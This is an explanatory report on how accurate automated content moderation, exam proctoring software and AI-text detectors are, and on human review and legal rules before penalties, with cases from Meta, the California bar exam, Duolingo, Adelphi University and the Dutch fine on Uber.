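Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%. Meta tracks the harmful content it fails to remove through prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking posts. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook up to the first half of 2026, the period covered by Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

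| Quarter | Correct share of removals | Violent content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 80–90% (December, both platforms) | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | No figure | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | No figure | Rose | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which affected measurement |
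| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | About 91% on Facebook | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Reported prevalence roughly tripled, to about one view in 500, but the threshold change cannot account for all of the increase. Meta changed how it labelled its samples in the third quarter of 2025, and announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The clearest evidence of a trade-off is the rise in the second quarter of 2025, because Meta attributed it to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

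Other categories changed less. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models, and the share of removals that were correct did not fall. Moving a threshold reduces one type of error by increasing the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

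A fall in mistakes may also mean only that Meta is removing less, as Social Media Today objected. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million for bullying, down from 7.9 million.

Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how accurate the remaining removals are. Suppose Meta used to remove 2,000 posts in some period, 15% of them by mistake, and then cut its mistakes by 75%.

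| | Removals | Mistakes | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| After, if 10% of removals are now mistakes | 750 | 75 | 675 |
| After, if 4% of removals are now mistakes | 1,875 | 75 | 1,800 |

At 10%, Meta avoids 225 mistakes but leaves up 1,025 posts that it would once have rightly removed, or about 4.6 for each mistake avoided. This trade-off is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post does more than 4.6 times as much harm as leaving a bad one up. At 4%, Meta makes fewer mistakes and also catches more violations. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, because Meta gave the 75% figure for the United States but the share of removals that were correct for the whole world. The global share and the drop in removals suggest the 10% case, though some of the posts that Meta stopped removing no longer broke its relaxed rules.

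A ratio that is reasonable for insults would be reckless for threats, so Meta's decision to keep searching automatically for severe violations makes sense. But Meta still missed some. In the case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and Meta dealt with the posts only after she complained to employees she knew.

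### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta estimates its precision by having reviewers re-examine a sample of removed items and label each as violating or not. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so a removal that correctly follows a bad rule does not count as a mistake. The precision estimate covers most enforcement actions but not all. It also concerns content, so it does not measure how many closed accounts belonged to innocent people.

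Comparisons with the 2024 estimate are also uncertain. That estimate left out spam attacks, and Meta does not mention this exclusion in its description of precision. If the newer figure includes such spam, which is often easy to recognise, part of the improvement to 91% comes from counting different things.

Outsiders can check little of this. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests whether Instagram's EU disclosures agree with one another. This can expose contradictions, but not an error that all the reports share. An outsider needs to see the post to check a decision, but according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account-ban cases that users took to an independent dispute body. Meta also has no comparable measure of some of the violations it misses. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not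 provide prevalence figures for misinformation like those it provides for bullying.

### Accounts closed by mistake

While Meta was reporting fewer mistaken removals, users were complaining about closed accounts. The BBC received hundreds of these complaints in 2025. In 2026 the Oversight Board received more than 750 usable public comments on its first account-ban case, most of them from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had not posted anything like it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). These numbers show that the problem is widespread, but they are not error rates, because some people who complained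 may have broken the rules and some who signed may never have lost an account.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal that had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta notified her that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

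Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted the material, the classifier may have flagged the post correctly, and Meta's error was to blame her for it. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened. Restoration does not always last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, then reinstated him a second time.

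Meta rarely explains why it bans an account, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the software misread a post, a hacker misused the account or a reviewer made a mistake. In October 2026 Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and later apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. A blind re-review of closed accounts could settle that accusation in a way that individual stories cannot.

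Meta has given AI a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals. In March, Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would remain at the centre of its approach, but Constantin reports that months later the company laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. A Meta spokesman told The New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those five cases are no evidence against the new tools. But a 13% reduction in mistakes is small. Where staff made 100 mistakes, the tools would make 87, and people like the Hansons would still need an appeal that worked.

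### Complaints and reversals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to contest moderation decisions and requires large platforms to report the results. Meta's figures for Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025 show that users contested a closed account more often than a removed post.

| | Posts removed | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14.3 million | 43.7 million |
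| Done automatically | 86% | 92% |
| Complaints | 1.5 million | 11.9 million |
| Restored after a complaint | 0.56 million | 4.6 million |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 37% | 39% |
| Restored, as a share of all removals or closures | 3.9% | 10.5% |

The shares are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern earlier decisions. Many of the closed accounts were probably fakes whose creators never complained, and some restored accounts may have broken a rule. But if only half of the restorations corrected a mistake, Meta wrongly closed more than two million Instagram accounts in the EU in six months. Of the accounts closed for fraud and deception, the charge against the Hansons, about a quarter were restored, and half of the complaints about these closures succeeded.

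Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from the owners of content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, such as Gigi Coloma's, which lasted almost three months. If 1% of the 13.4 million complaints in the table took that long, 134,000 users would have waited months.

Reversal rates also vary by rule. Meta restored 59% of the Instagram posts whose owners contested a removal for nudity, but only 16% of those contested for hateful conduct. Nudity classifiers may make more mistakes, or people may contest correct removals more often when the rule is hateful conduct.

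Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses, whether or not the user is known to have been innocent. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for ordinary Instagram posts it was higher in every EU language, ranging from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. The combined rate is evidently lower because it includes other kinds of action. Danish users may appeal more often, but a gap this large is a good reason to re-review a random sample of removals in Danish.

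The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that companies reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally across all platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

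Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in these reports to a self-graded error rate, but it has all the problems of ride-hailing reinstatement rates. YouTube also issued more than 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which may deter some users with good cases from complaining.

The share of automated decisions that are wrong can be much lower than the share of complaints that succeed. According to Global Dating Insights, later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions, so 2.4% were wrong, yet 46.2% of complaints succeeded. At that error rate, 24 of every 1,000 removals would be wrong. If 14 of those 24 users complained, along with 16 whose posts did break the rules, accurate reviewers would reverse 47% of complaints. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them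 automatically. Even with an error rate of 2.4%, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals would have been mistakes.

### Choosing and testing thresholds

A platform can reasonably hide a post on evidence too weak to justify closing the account. Under the illustrative cost ratios used for couriers, Meta's average of about 91% correct removals would barely justify a month's suspension and falls well short of the 98% needed for permanent deactivation.

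Requiring several strikes does not fully solve this. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 0.1% of innocent posts, gives a strike for every removal and closes an account at five strikes in a year. If errors are independent, somebody who posts 100 times a year has almost no chance of losing the account by mistake. A shop that posts 1,000 times has about a 0.4% chance, and one that posts 3,000 times has about an 18% chance. The risk is greatest for people who post often, many of whom do so for a living. Setting the limit as a share of posts would remove much of the difference.

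The Oversight Board wants more penalties between a warning and a permanent ban, such as a read-only period in which the user can see the account but not post. Meta lets users erase a first, non-severe strike by completing a short course. Users erased over two million strikes this way, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they had not known the rule they broke. An employer could likewise respond to a first minor flag by explaining the rule.

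Before Meta fully launches a new classifier, the software only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers check those decisions against current posts. An employer can test a new threshold in the same way, without penalising anybody.

Meta's handling of the 2025 change is a poorer example to follow. Meta altered thresholds, filters, signals, review steps and rules within a few months, then changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. It could have raised the threshold for a random tenth of posts and compared them with the rest. An operator that has to change its measurement method can relabel an old sample with the new method to keep the figures comparable.

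It should also publish both types of error for each penalty, because the 75% fall in mistakes does not show the rise in violent content, and the figures for posts do not include the closed accounts.

### Where employment differs

Most people lose no income when Meta removes their posts, so Meta can tolerate more mistakes than an employer that dismisses workers. An employer should not cite 91% precision as an industry standard, because at that precision nine of every 100 dismissed workers would be innocent and would lose their wages.

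Posts are also easier to judge again, because the platform still has the picture or text and a second reviewer can often see what was wrong with the first decision. The photograph of a late parcel does not show whether the gate was locked, so an employer needs other records and the worker's account. An employer that copied Meta's median of 0.9 hours would probably decide before it had either.

A warehouse with 200 workers may see only a few serious violations a year, too few to compare thresholds as Meta can with millions of posts. It would need to pool its results with other sites that use the same monitor, or rely on its vendor's tests.

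The comparison is much closer for people like Coloma and the Hansons, who earn their living through their accounts. A platform can often identify these accounts because they advertise, sell or receive payments. If it applied a higher threshold to them, fraudsters would set up business accounts to benefit. It could instead keep the same threshold for flags but have a person investigate before closing a business account, hiding only the suspect posts in the meantime.

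## Reviewing a flag before anyone is penalised: evidence from exam proctoring

If a monitor is too inaccurate to justify a penalty, an employer can sometimes still use its flags as a reason to look further, and penalise only the people whose guilt a second check confirms. Exam boards have tried this on a large scale, because webcam software can flag a third of the candidates in a single exam.

### How a second stage works

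In the courier example, the monitor flags 90 fraudsters and 198 honest couriers. Suppose a reviewer investigates all 288 and clears 90% of the honest couriers, but also clears 10% of the fraudsters by mistake. The platform would then penalise 81 fraudsters and about 20 honest couriers, and the share of penalties that fall on honest couriers would drop from 69% to 20%.

The platform now penalises an honest courier only if both the monitor and the reviewer are wrong, which happens to 0.2% of honest couriers (2% × 10%). Both must be right for it to penalise a fraudster, so it penalises 81% of fraudsters (90% × 90%). Review therefore raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%, and the reviewer cannot catch any fraudster whom the monitor failed to flag.

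For that reason, a two-stage system usually has a sensitive first stage, which misses few violations, and a stricter second stage, which may have to be much stricter. Suppose the platform lowers the monitor's threshold so that it flags 98% of fraudsters and 10% of honest couriers. The reviewer now has 1,088 cases instead of 288. If the reviewer is as accurate as before, the platform would penalise 88 fraudsters and 99 honest couriers, so more than half of the penalties would be wrongful. To bring the number of honest couriers penalised back down to 20, the reviewer would have to clear 98% of those flagged.

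In the original example, an upheld flag has an 80% chance of being correct. Under the illustrative cost ratios, that is enough for a warning but not for a month's suspension, which needs 91%. The reviewer could reach 91% by clearing about 96% of the flagged honest couriers while upholding 90% of the flags on fraudsters.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. Suppose the monitor flagged half of the 198 honest couriers because their selfies were dark or blurred, and the reviewer sees only the same selfies. If the reviewer upholds all 99 of those flags and clears 90% of the others, 109 honest couriers remain flagged alongside the 81 fraudsters, so 57% of the upheld flags are wrong. A video call would avoid this by giving the reviewer evidence the monitor didn't have.

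### The California bar exam

In October 2020 California held its bar exam online for the first time. Law graduates must pass this exam to practise. According to the State Bar of California, 9,301 people sat the exam, 8,920 of them online. ExamSoft's software recorded the online candidates through their webcams and microphones. The figures for each stage come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

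| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

A State Bar spokeswoman confirmed the figure of 47 in Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). Six more cases were still pending, so the total could have risen to 53.

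The digital-rights group EFF points out that the California bar cleared 98% of the people flagged, but that is not exactly the share who were wrongly flagged. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020), reviewers upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, so some people they cleared may have broken a rule. But the 47 upheld cases included people who had food or drink in the exam area or left the camera's view, neither of which proves cheating. Even so, when software flags 36% of candidates and reviewers can confirm violations for only 0.5% of all candidates, a flag is very weak evidence against any one person.

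Bloomberg Law reported that professional proctors reviewed the flags and chose which ones led to notices. The bar's management staff then threw out 379 of the 432 notices. But Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, told ABA Journal that, to save time, the bar had sent the notices without anyone reviewing the flagged files.

Notices were alarming to receive, although they were not findings of guilt. According to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*, possible sanctions included a score of zero for the whole exam and a negative mark in the assessment of a candidate's character. Candidates had ten days to reply, and lawyers said some notices were undated. An earlier EFF article quotes notices with accusations as brief as "No audible sound was detected", and says candidates could not see the video before they replied. Many people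 with Lenovo laptops seem to have been flagged because the software could not use the internal microphone, although it had done so in the practice exam.

Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay question, and he spent almost three hours on the phone trying to get help from the bar and ExamSoft. He later received a notice for using an electronic device. He had used a phone, as the flag indicated, but the bar could have looked for a record of his calls before it wrote to him, just as Amazon could have checked Stephen Normandin's calls about the locked gate. If the bar had upheld the notice, Dulaney might have had no hearing, because Bloomberg Tax lists having an electronic device among the "indisputable" offences that candidates could not contest at a hearing.

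The bar was right to ask candidates for their side before it made a finding, since the candidate may be the only person who knows that a laptop crashed. The bar would have got better answers if it had sent the video with the question. It could also have dealt with known microphone faults without contacting anyone.

### Similar software in other states

New York investigated 13 of that month's 5,150 remote candidates. By January it had closed nine of these cases without action, and four were pending. In Florida, staff reviewed each video the software had flagged, which left what the board's director called a "relatively small number" of the 2,186 candidates for further inquiry. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to its 1,116 remote candidates, and Tennessee withheld the scores of six of its 677.

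The share of candidates who were sent notices in California was 19 times the share investigated in New York. ABA Journal reports that ExamSoft provided the software for the October exam and let each state decide what counted as a violation. Californians are unlikely to have broken the rules 19 times as often as New Yorkers, so most of the difference probably came from the examiners' choices. Greg Sarab, who runs another exam-software company, suggested that some states may have sent notices for harmless behaviour that others ignored, such as a glance off-screen.

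This comparison does not show that New York's process was more accurate. Neither New York nor Florida reported how many candidates the software flagged, so outsiders cannot calculate what share their staff cleared. An investigation in New York may also come later in the process than a notice in California. New York may have let cheats through. At California's rate of upheld violations, it would have had about 27 cases, but it had at most four. The other 23 or so might instead have been people with snacks on their desks whom New York saw no reason to pursue.

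### What proctoring misses

A process may accuse few people because it is bad at catching cheats. Testing this requires people who are known to have cheated. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlled experiment in which 30 computer science students at a Dutch university took an exam under a widely used webcam monitor. The researchers asked six students to cheat by technical means and five others to act nervously but answer honestly.

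Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing each student's role caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. The samples are so small that, by the calculation behind the rule of three, Proctorio's true detection rate could be as high as 39% and its false-positive rate as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The cheats were also more skilled than most students and were free to plan together.

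The reviewers' method helps to explain why they did little better than the software. They were supposed to watch a whole recording only if Proctorio had given it a suspicion score above 30%. For scores from 21% to 30% they clicked on the moments marked as suspicious, and for lower scores they made a spot check. They found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the marked moments. Reviewers were therefore unlikely to look closely at a student who cheated in a way the software did not mark as suspicious.

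Live human proctors also miss a lot of cheating. In Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), undercover candidates followed cheating scripts in more than 100 sittings of professional exams, some remote and some in test centres. Proctors missed over 90% of the attempts. In the remote exams, 60% of the undercover candidates finished with another person in the room. Another 31% left the camera's view for an unauthorised break and returned unchallenged. California sent notices for this kind of conduct. Caveon sells an alternative to conventional proctoring, so it has an interest in these results.

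Surveys also suggest that cheating is more common than California's 0.5% rate. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. Bar candidates have more to lose than most students, but the 47 upheld cases were probably not the only violations among 8,920 people.

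Proctoring may still prevent some cheating that it could not detect. In two online courses with 648 students, average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after webcam proctoring began, though stress and other changes between terms may explain part of the drop. Bergmans and colleagues say online proctoring is like a placebo and has some effect because students believe it works. If so, examiners can keep most of the benefit without punishing anyone on weak evidence.

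### Flags that nobody reviews

A second-stage review protects people only if someone does it. In May 2021, ProctorU, one of the largest proctoring companies, stopped selling services in which software flagged candidates and schools had to do all the checking (ProctorU, 2021). Its data showed that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. A separate audit at the University of Iowa found that staff had reviewed 14%.

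The 11% figure does not show what happened to the other 89%, so it does not establish EFF's conclusion that schools were punishing students over flags that nobody had checked. Some schools may have done so. A school could also have ignored its flags altogether, which would harm no innocent students but would also catch no cheats.

Reviewing takes time that teachers do not have. ProctorU estimated that checking the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students can take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, too little to watch each recording in full. The company's chief executive wrote in Times Higher Education that teachers have 85% fewer incidents to review when a trained proctor screens the recordings first. ProctorU was selling the trained proctors' services, and the 85% figure does not show whether they removed the right incidents.

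More layers of review do not guarantee a better result either. ExamSoft told US senators that trained proctors reviewed its recordings and that a second person resolved any discrepancies before the client received a report. EFF asked why California had to clear nearly everyone flagged if ExamSoft's account was true.

For the courier platform, spending 20 minutes on each of the 288 flags would take 96 hours a month and cost $3,840 at $40 an hour. Clearing 178 honest couriers would save the platform about $10,700 in replacement costs, at the earlier figure of $60 each. Mistakenly clearing the nine fraudsters would cost $1,800, so the platform would still save money overall. If a proper investigation took an hour, reviews would cost $11,520 and the platform would lose money, although honest couriers would keep about $356,000 in earnings. A platform that counts only its own costs will therefore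 prefer the 20-minute review to a proper investigation.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a machine's judgement too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) measured it among proctors of the Duolingo English Test, a high-stakes online exam. Duolingo's software analyses the rhythm of a candidate's typing to detect text copied from another source. At the threshold in use, it flags about 1% of candidates who are not copying. A proctor then checks the recording and decides whether to accept the flag.

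For each of two experiments, the researchers picked 170 sessions that the software had not flagged and in which proctors had found no misconduct. They secretly added a fake flag to each session and sent it back for review. In the first experiment, proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags. The flags themselves probably changed the proctors' judgment, since the earlier review had cleared the same sessions.

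Duolingo then rewrote the instructions. The original version listed irregular typing as a reason to accept a flag, so proctors could confirm a flag using the same evidence that had triggered it. Duolingo removed this reason, added the presence of an outside source such as a second screen or notes, and told proctors to reject the flag if they saw nothing suspicious in the video. In the second experiment, proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags. They also rejected 13% of the software's real flags, up from 9%, though nobody knows how many of those flags were correct.

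The table applies these rates to the courier example, on the assumption that the real flags were all correct.

| Reviewer | Honest couriers penalised | Fraudsters penalised | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 90 | 69% |
| As accurate as Duolingo's proctors under the old instructions | 99 | 82 | 55% |
| As accurate as Duolingo's proctors under the new instructions | 57 | 78 | 42% |
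| Clears 90% of honest couriers and 10% of fraudsters | 20 | 81 | 20% |

Better instructions helped a good deal with little downside, but a reviewer this accurate would still fail to clear far too many innocent people for its decisions to justify suspensions. The true error rate could be higher, because the software had found nothing suspicious about the typing in the test sessions, and proctors may find it harder to clear an honest person whose typing does resemble copying. The experiments also took place about five months apart and used different sessions, so the new instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

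Under the old instructions, the proctors rejected 68% of the fake flags on American, Canadian and French candidates, 40% of those on Indian candidates and 18% of those on Chinese candidates. Under the new instructions, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. These percentages are rough because each group had 15 to 30 people, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Chinese and Western candidates under the old instructions. Even when false flags are equally common across groups, review can therefore make wrongful penalties more common for some of them, so employers should measure errors by group both before and after review.

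### Accusations of writing with AI

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. A teacher who gets a high score from one may have only the essay to examine, whereas a proctor can watch a video. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay that the detector Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. He denied using AI to write it and sent the university results from two other detectors that classified it as human work.

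The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His professor then emailed him that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible". Newby appealed, but the same officer turned him down, relying on the professor's evidence and replying that a group of faculty had found it good enough.

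In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from the student's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results, and that sending an appeal to the person who made the original decision defeated its purpose. The court did not decide who wrote the essay. The law firm LCW concludes in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear an appeal.

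A second detector is a poor way to check a flag from the first, since both examine the same text. If both give a high score, they may have reacted to the same plain style. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason not to punish anyone based on either. A case at a Californian college collapsed when the investigator's detector contradicted the professor's, according to the Miami Herald's *Inside college AI cheating wars*. Saved drafts or a conversation about the essay would give a reviewer different evidence.

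Collecting such evidence can burden the accused. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that the Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. Staff asked some students for their notes and internet search histories. The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any based solely on Turnitin's detector, which it dismissed immediately. However, internal documents indicated that it had regularly relied on the detector's report. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

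One nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", and she is convinced this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. She suffered a penalty even though the review reached the right answer.

AI detectors have become more accurate. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites an older test in which detectors had an average false-positive rate of 61.3% on one set of human essays, though they classified American eighth graders' essays almost perfectly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any applicant could have used AI. Both had very low false-positive rates at their strict settings. When the researchers lowered GPTZero's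 confidence threshold and also counted essays it labelled "mixed" as AI use, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several essays.

Turnitin puts its error rate below 1%, but an honest student faces that risk with every essay, so even a good detector's flags need a second check before anyone is penalised.

Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at the University of California San Diego, objects to the phrase "falsely accused". She told the newspaper that she has met hundreds of students facing allegations over AI, and that such students may really mean that the university had no proper procedure or did not follow the one it had. Her point applies to Newby's case, because an unfair process leaves nobody able to tell whether the accused is innocent.

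### How drug testing handles a positive result

US federal rules for drug testing transport workers, such as truck drivers, separate the flag from the penalty more carefully than most exam boards do. According to WFQA, if the first screen gives a suspicious result, the laboratory repeats the analysis with mass spectrometry, which can distinguish a drug from substances with a similar structure. A doctor known as a medical review officer then looks for a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription.

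The confirmatory test catches sensing errors, where the drug was never present, while the doctor catches cases where it was present for a legitimate reason. Better chemistry would not reveal that reason.

The doctor has real independence. Under eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, medical review officers must pass an exam on the subject and requalify every five years, and they may not profit from the employer's choice of laboratory. They must normally speak to the worker before confirming a positive result, and they or their staff must try to reach the worker at least three times over 24 hours. The employer does not usually learn of the result until the doctor has verified it, even if the doctor is on its payroll.

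The worker also keeps working in the meantime. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21* forbids employers to take people off duty over an unverified drug test result without a waiver. Even with a waiver, the employer had to keep paying them as usual, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The ban is narrow, and employers may still have other grounds for taking someone off safety-sensitive work, such as an accident, according to the department's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21 Q&A*. But a truck driver can keep driving while a doctor checks a positive laboratory result, whereas a courier whose selfie does not match cannot start work. A platform that suspends people before review should have to explain why its risk is more urgent than the risk on the road.

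The process has gaps. If a worker doesn't call back within 72 hours of a message from the employer, the doctor can treat the result as positive without an interview, though the doctor may reopen the case if illness or something similar prevented the call. The Department of Transportation also lets doctors change a result when the laboratory has mixed up two samples or when certain new evidence arrives within 60 days. But doctors must ignore any test a worker arranges privately, and they cannot settle a dispute about what happened when the sample was taken unless the official form records it, according to J. J. Keller (2024). Both checks could therefore miss an error made at the collection site.

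No platform could afford to have a doctor review every rejected selfie, but it could reserve this kind of review for suspensions and deactivations, and settle milder cases by asking the worker about them.

### Telling real review from nominal review

An employer may add a reviewer mainly because the law requires one. The share of flags that reviewers clear does not show whether they are doing their job, because a low share could mean that the monitor is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive. The answers to these questions are more informative.

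| Question | Real review | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer examine? | Evidence the monitor did not use, such as support calls or the worker's account | The monitor's score and the data behind it |
| How many flags get a review before a penalty? | All of them, with a record of each | An unknown share, or only those that workers contest |
| What happens if nobody reviews a flag in time? | The flag lapses | The flag becomes a penalty |
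| How long does a case take? | Long enough to go through the evidence | Less time than the relevant footage lasts |
| How do reviewers perform on planted cases? | The employer knows how many false flags they clear and real ones they uphold, for each group | Nobody has tested them |
| Can the reviewer cancel the penalty? | Yes, without permission and without harm to their own rating | No, the reviewer can only make a recommendation |
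| What does the worker receive before the decision? | A specific accusation, the evidence and time to reply | A vague notice, or nothing |
| What happens to pay in the meantime? | It continues | It stops |
| Who hears an appeal? | Someone who took no part in the decision | The person who made it |

An employer that can run only one of these checks should plant test cases, because reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority will probably do badly on them.

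## What the law requires before and after an automated penalty

The EU rules and American city laws discussed here regulate procedure, such as who must make the decision and how quickly the worker must get an answer. None of the main laws on automated penalties limits how often an employer may be wrong. An employer can therefore follow the correct procedure and still penalise many innocent people, or break the law with an accurate monitor. Suppose one delivery platform lets software suspend couriers and 1% of its suspensions are wrongful, while at a rival, staff decide every case and 40% are wrongful. In the EU, the first platform is more likely to be fined.

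### Article 22 and the fine on Uber

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, come with safeguards. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the GDPR restricts using a score to cut off someone's income before anybody has looked at the case, but does not ban scoring or deactivating drivers in general.

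In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking this rule and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it on because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes two kinds of deactivation in which no human took part. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A person might have found an innocent explanation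 for either, such as a closed road or a passenger who never turned up. But Uber would have breached Article 22 even if all the drivers had been cheating.

Uber denies much of this and has appealed. It says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it never automated any permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 overstates the amount per affected driver, at about €6.5 million, because that count covers a single year and leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.9% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%.

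Uber's point about brief suspensions matters more for anyone designing a similar system, since a brief suspension has a lower cost ratio than a permanent one. But the authority treated temporary suspensions as significant decisions too, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. Unless the appeal changes that, a person has to review the software's flag before the account is suspended.

According to Sterling and PPC Land, the case covers 2018 to 2022. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) gives 2020 to 2022, and CNIL's announcement gives no dates. The longer period is more likely, since drivers who complained in 2020 were probably complaining about suspensions that had already happened. According to PPC Land, the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

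Adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes would not solve the problem. In draft guidance opened for consultation in March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. This is a sensible minimum, but Duolingo's proctors had the power to reject flags and still accepted half of the fake ones under their old instructions. A regulator can check whether reviewers have this power much more easily than whether they judge cases well.

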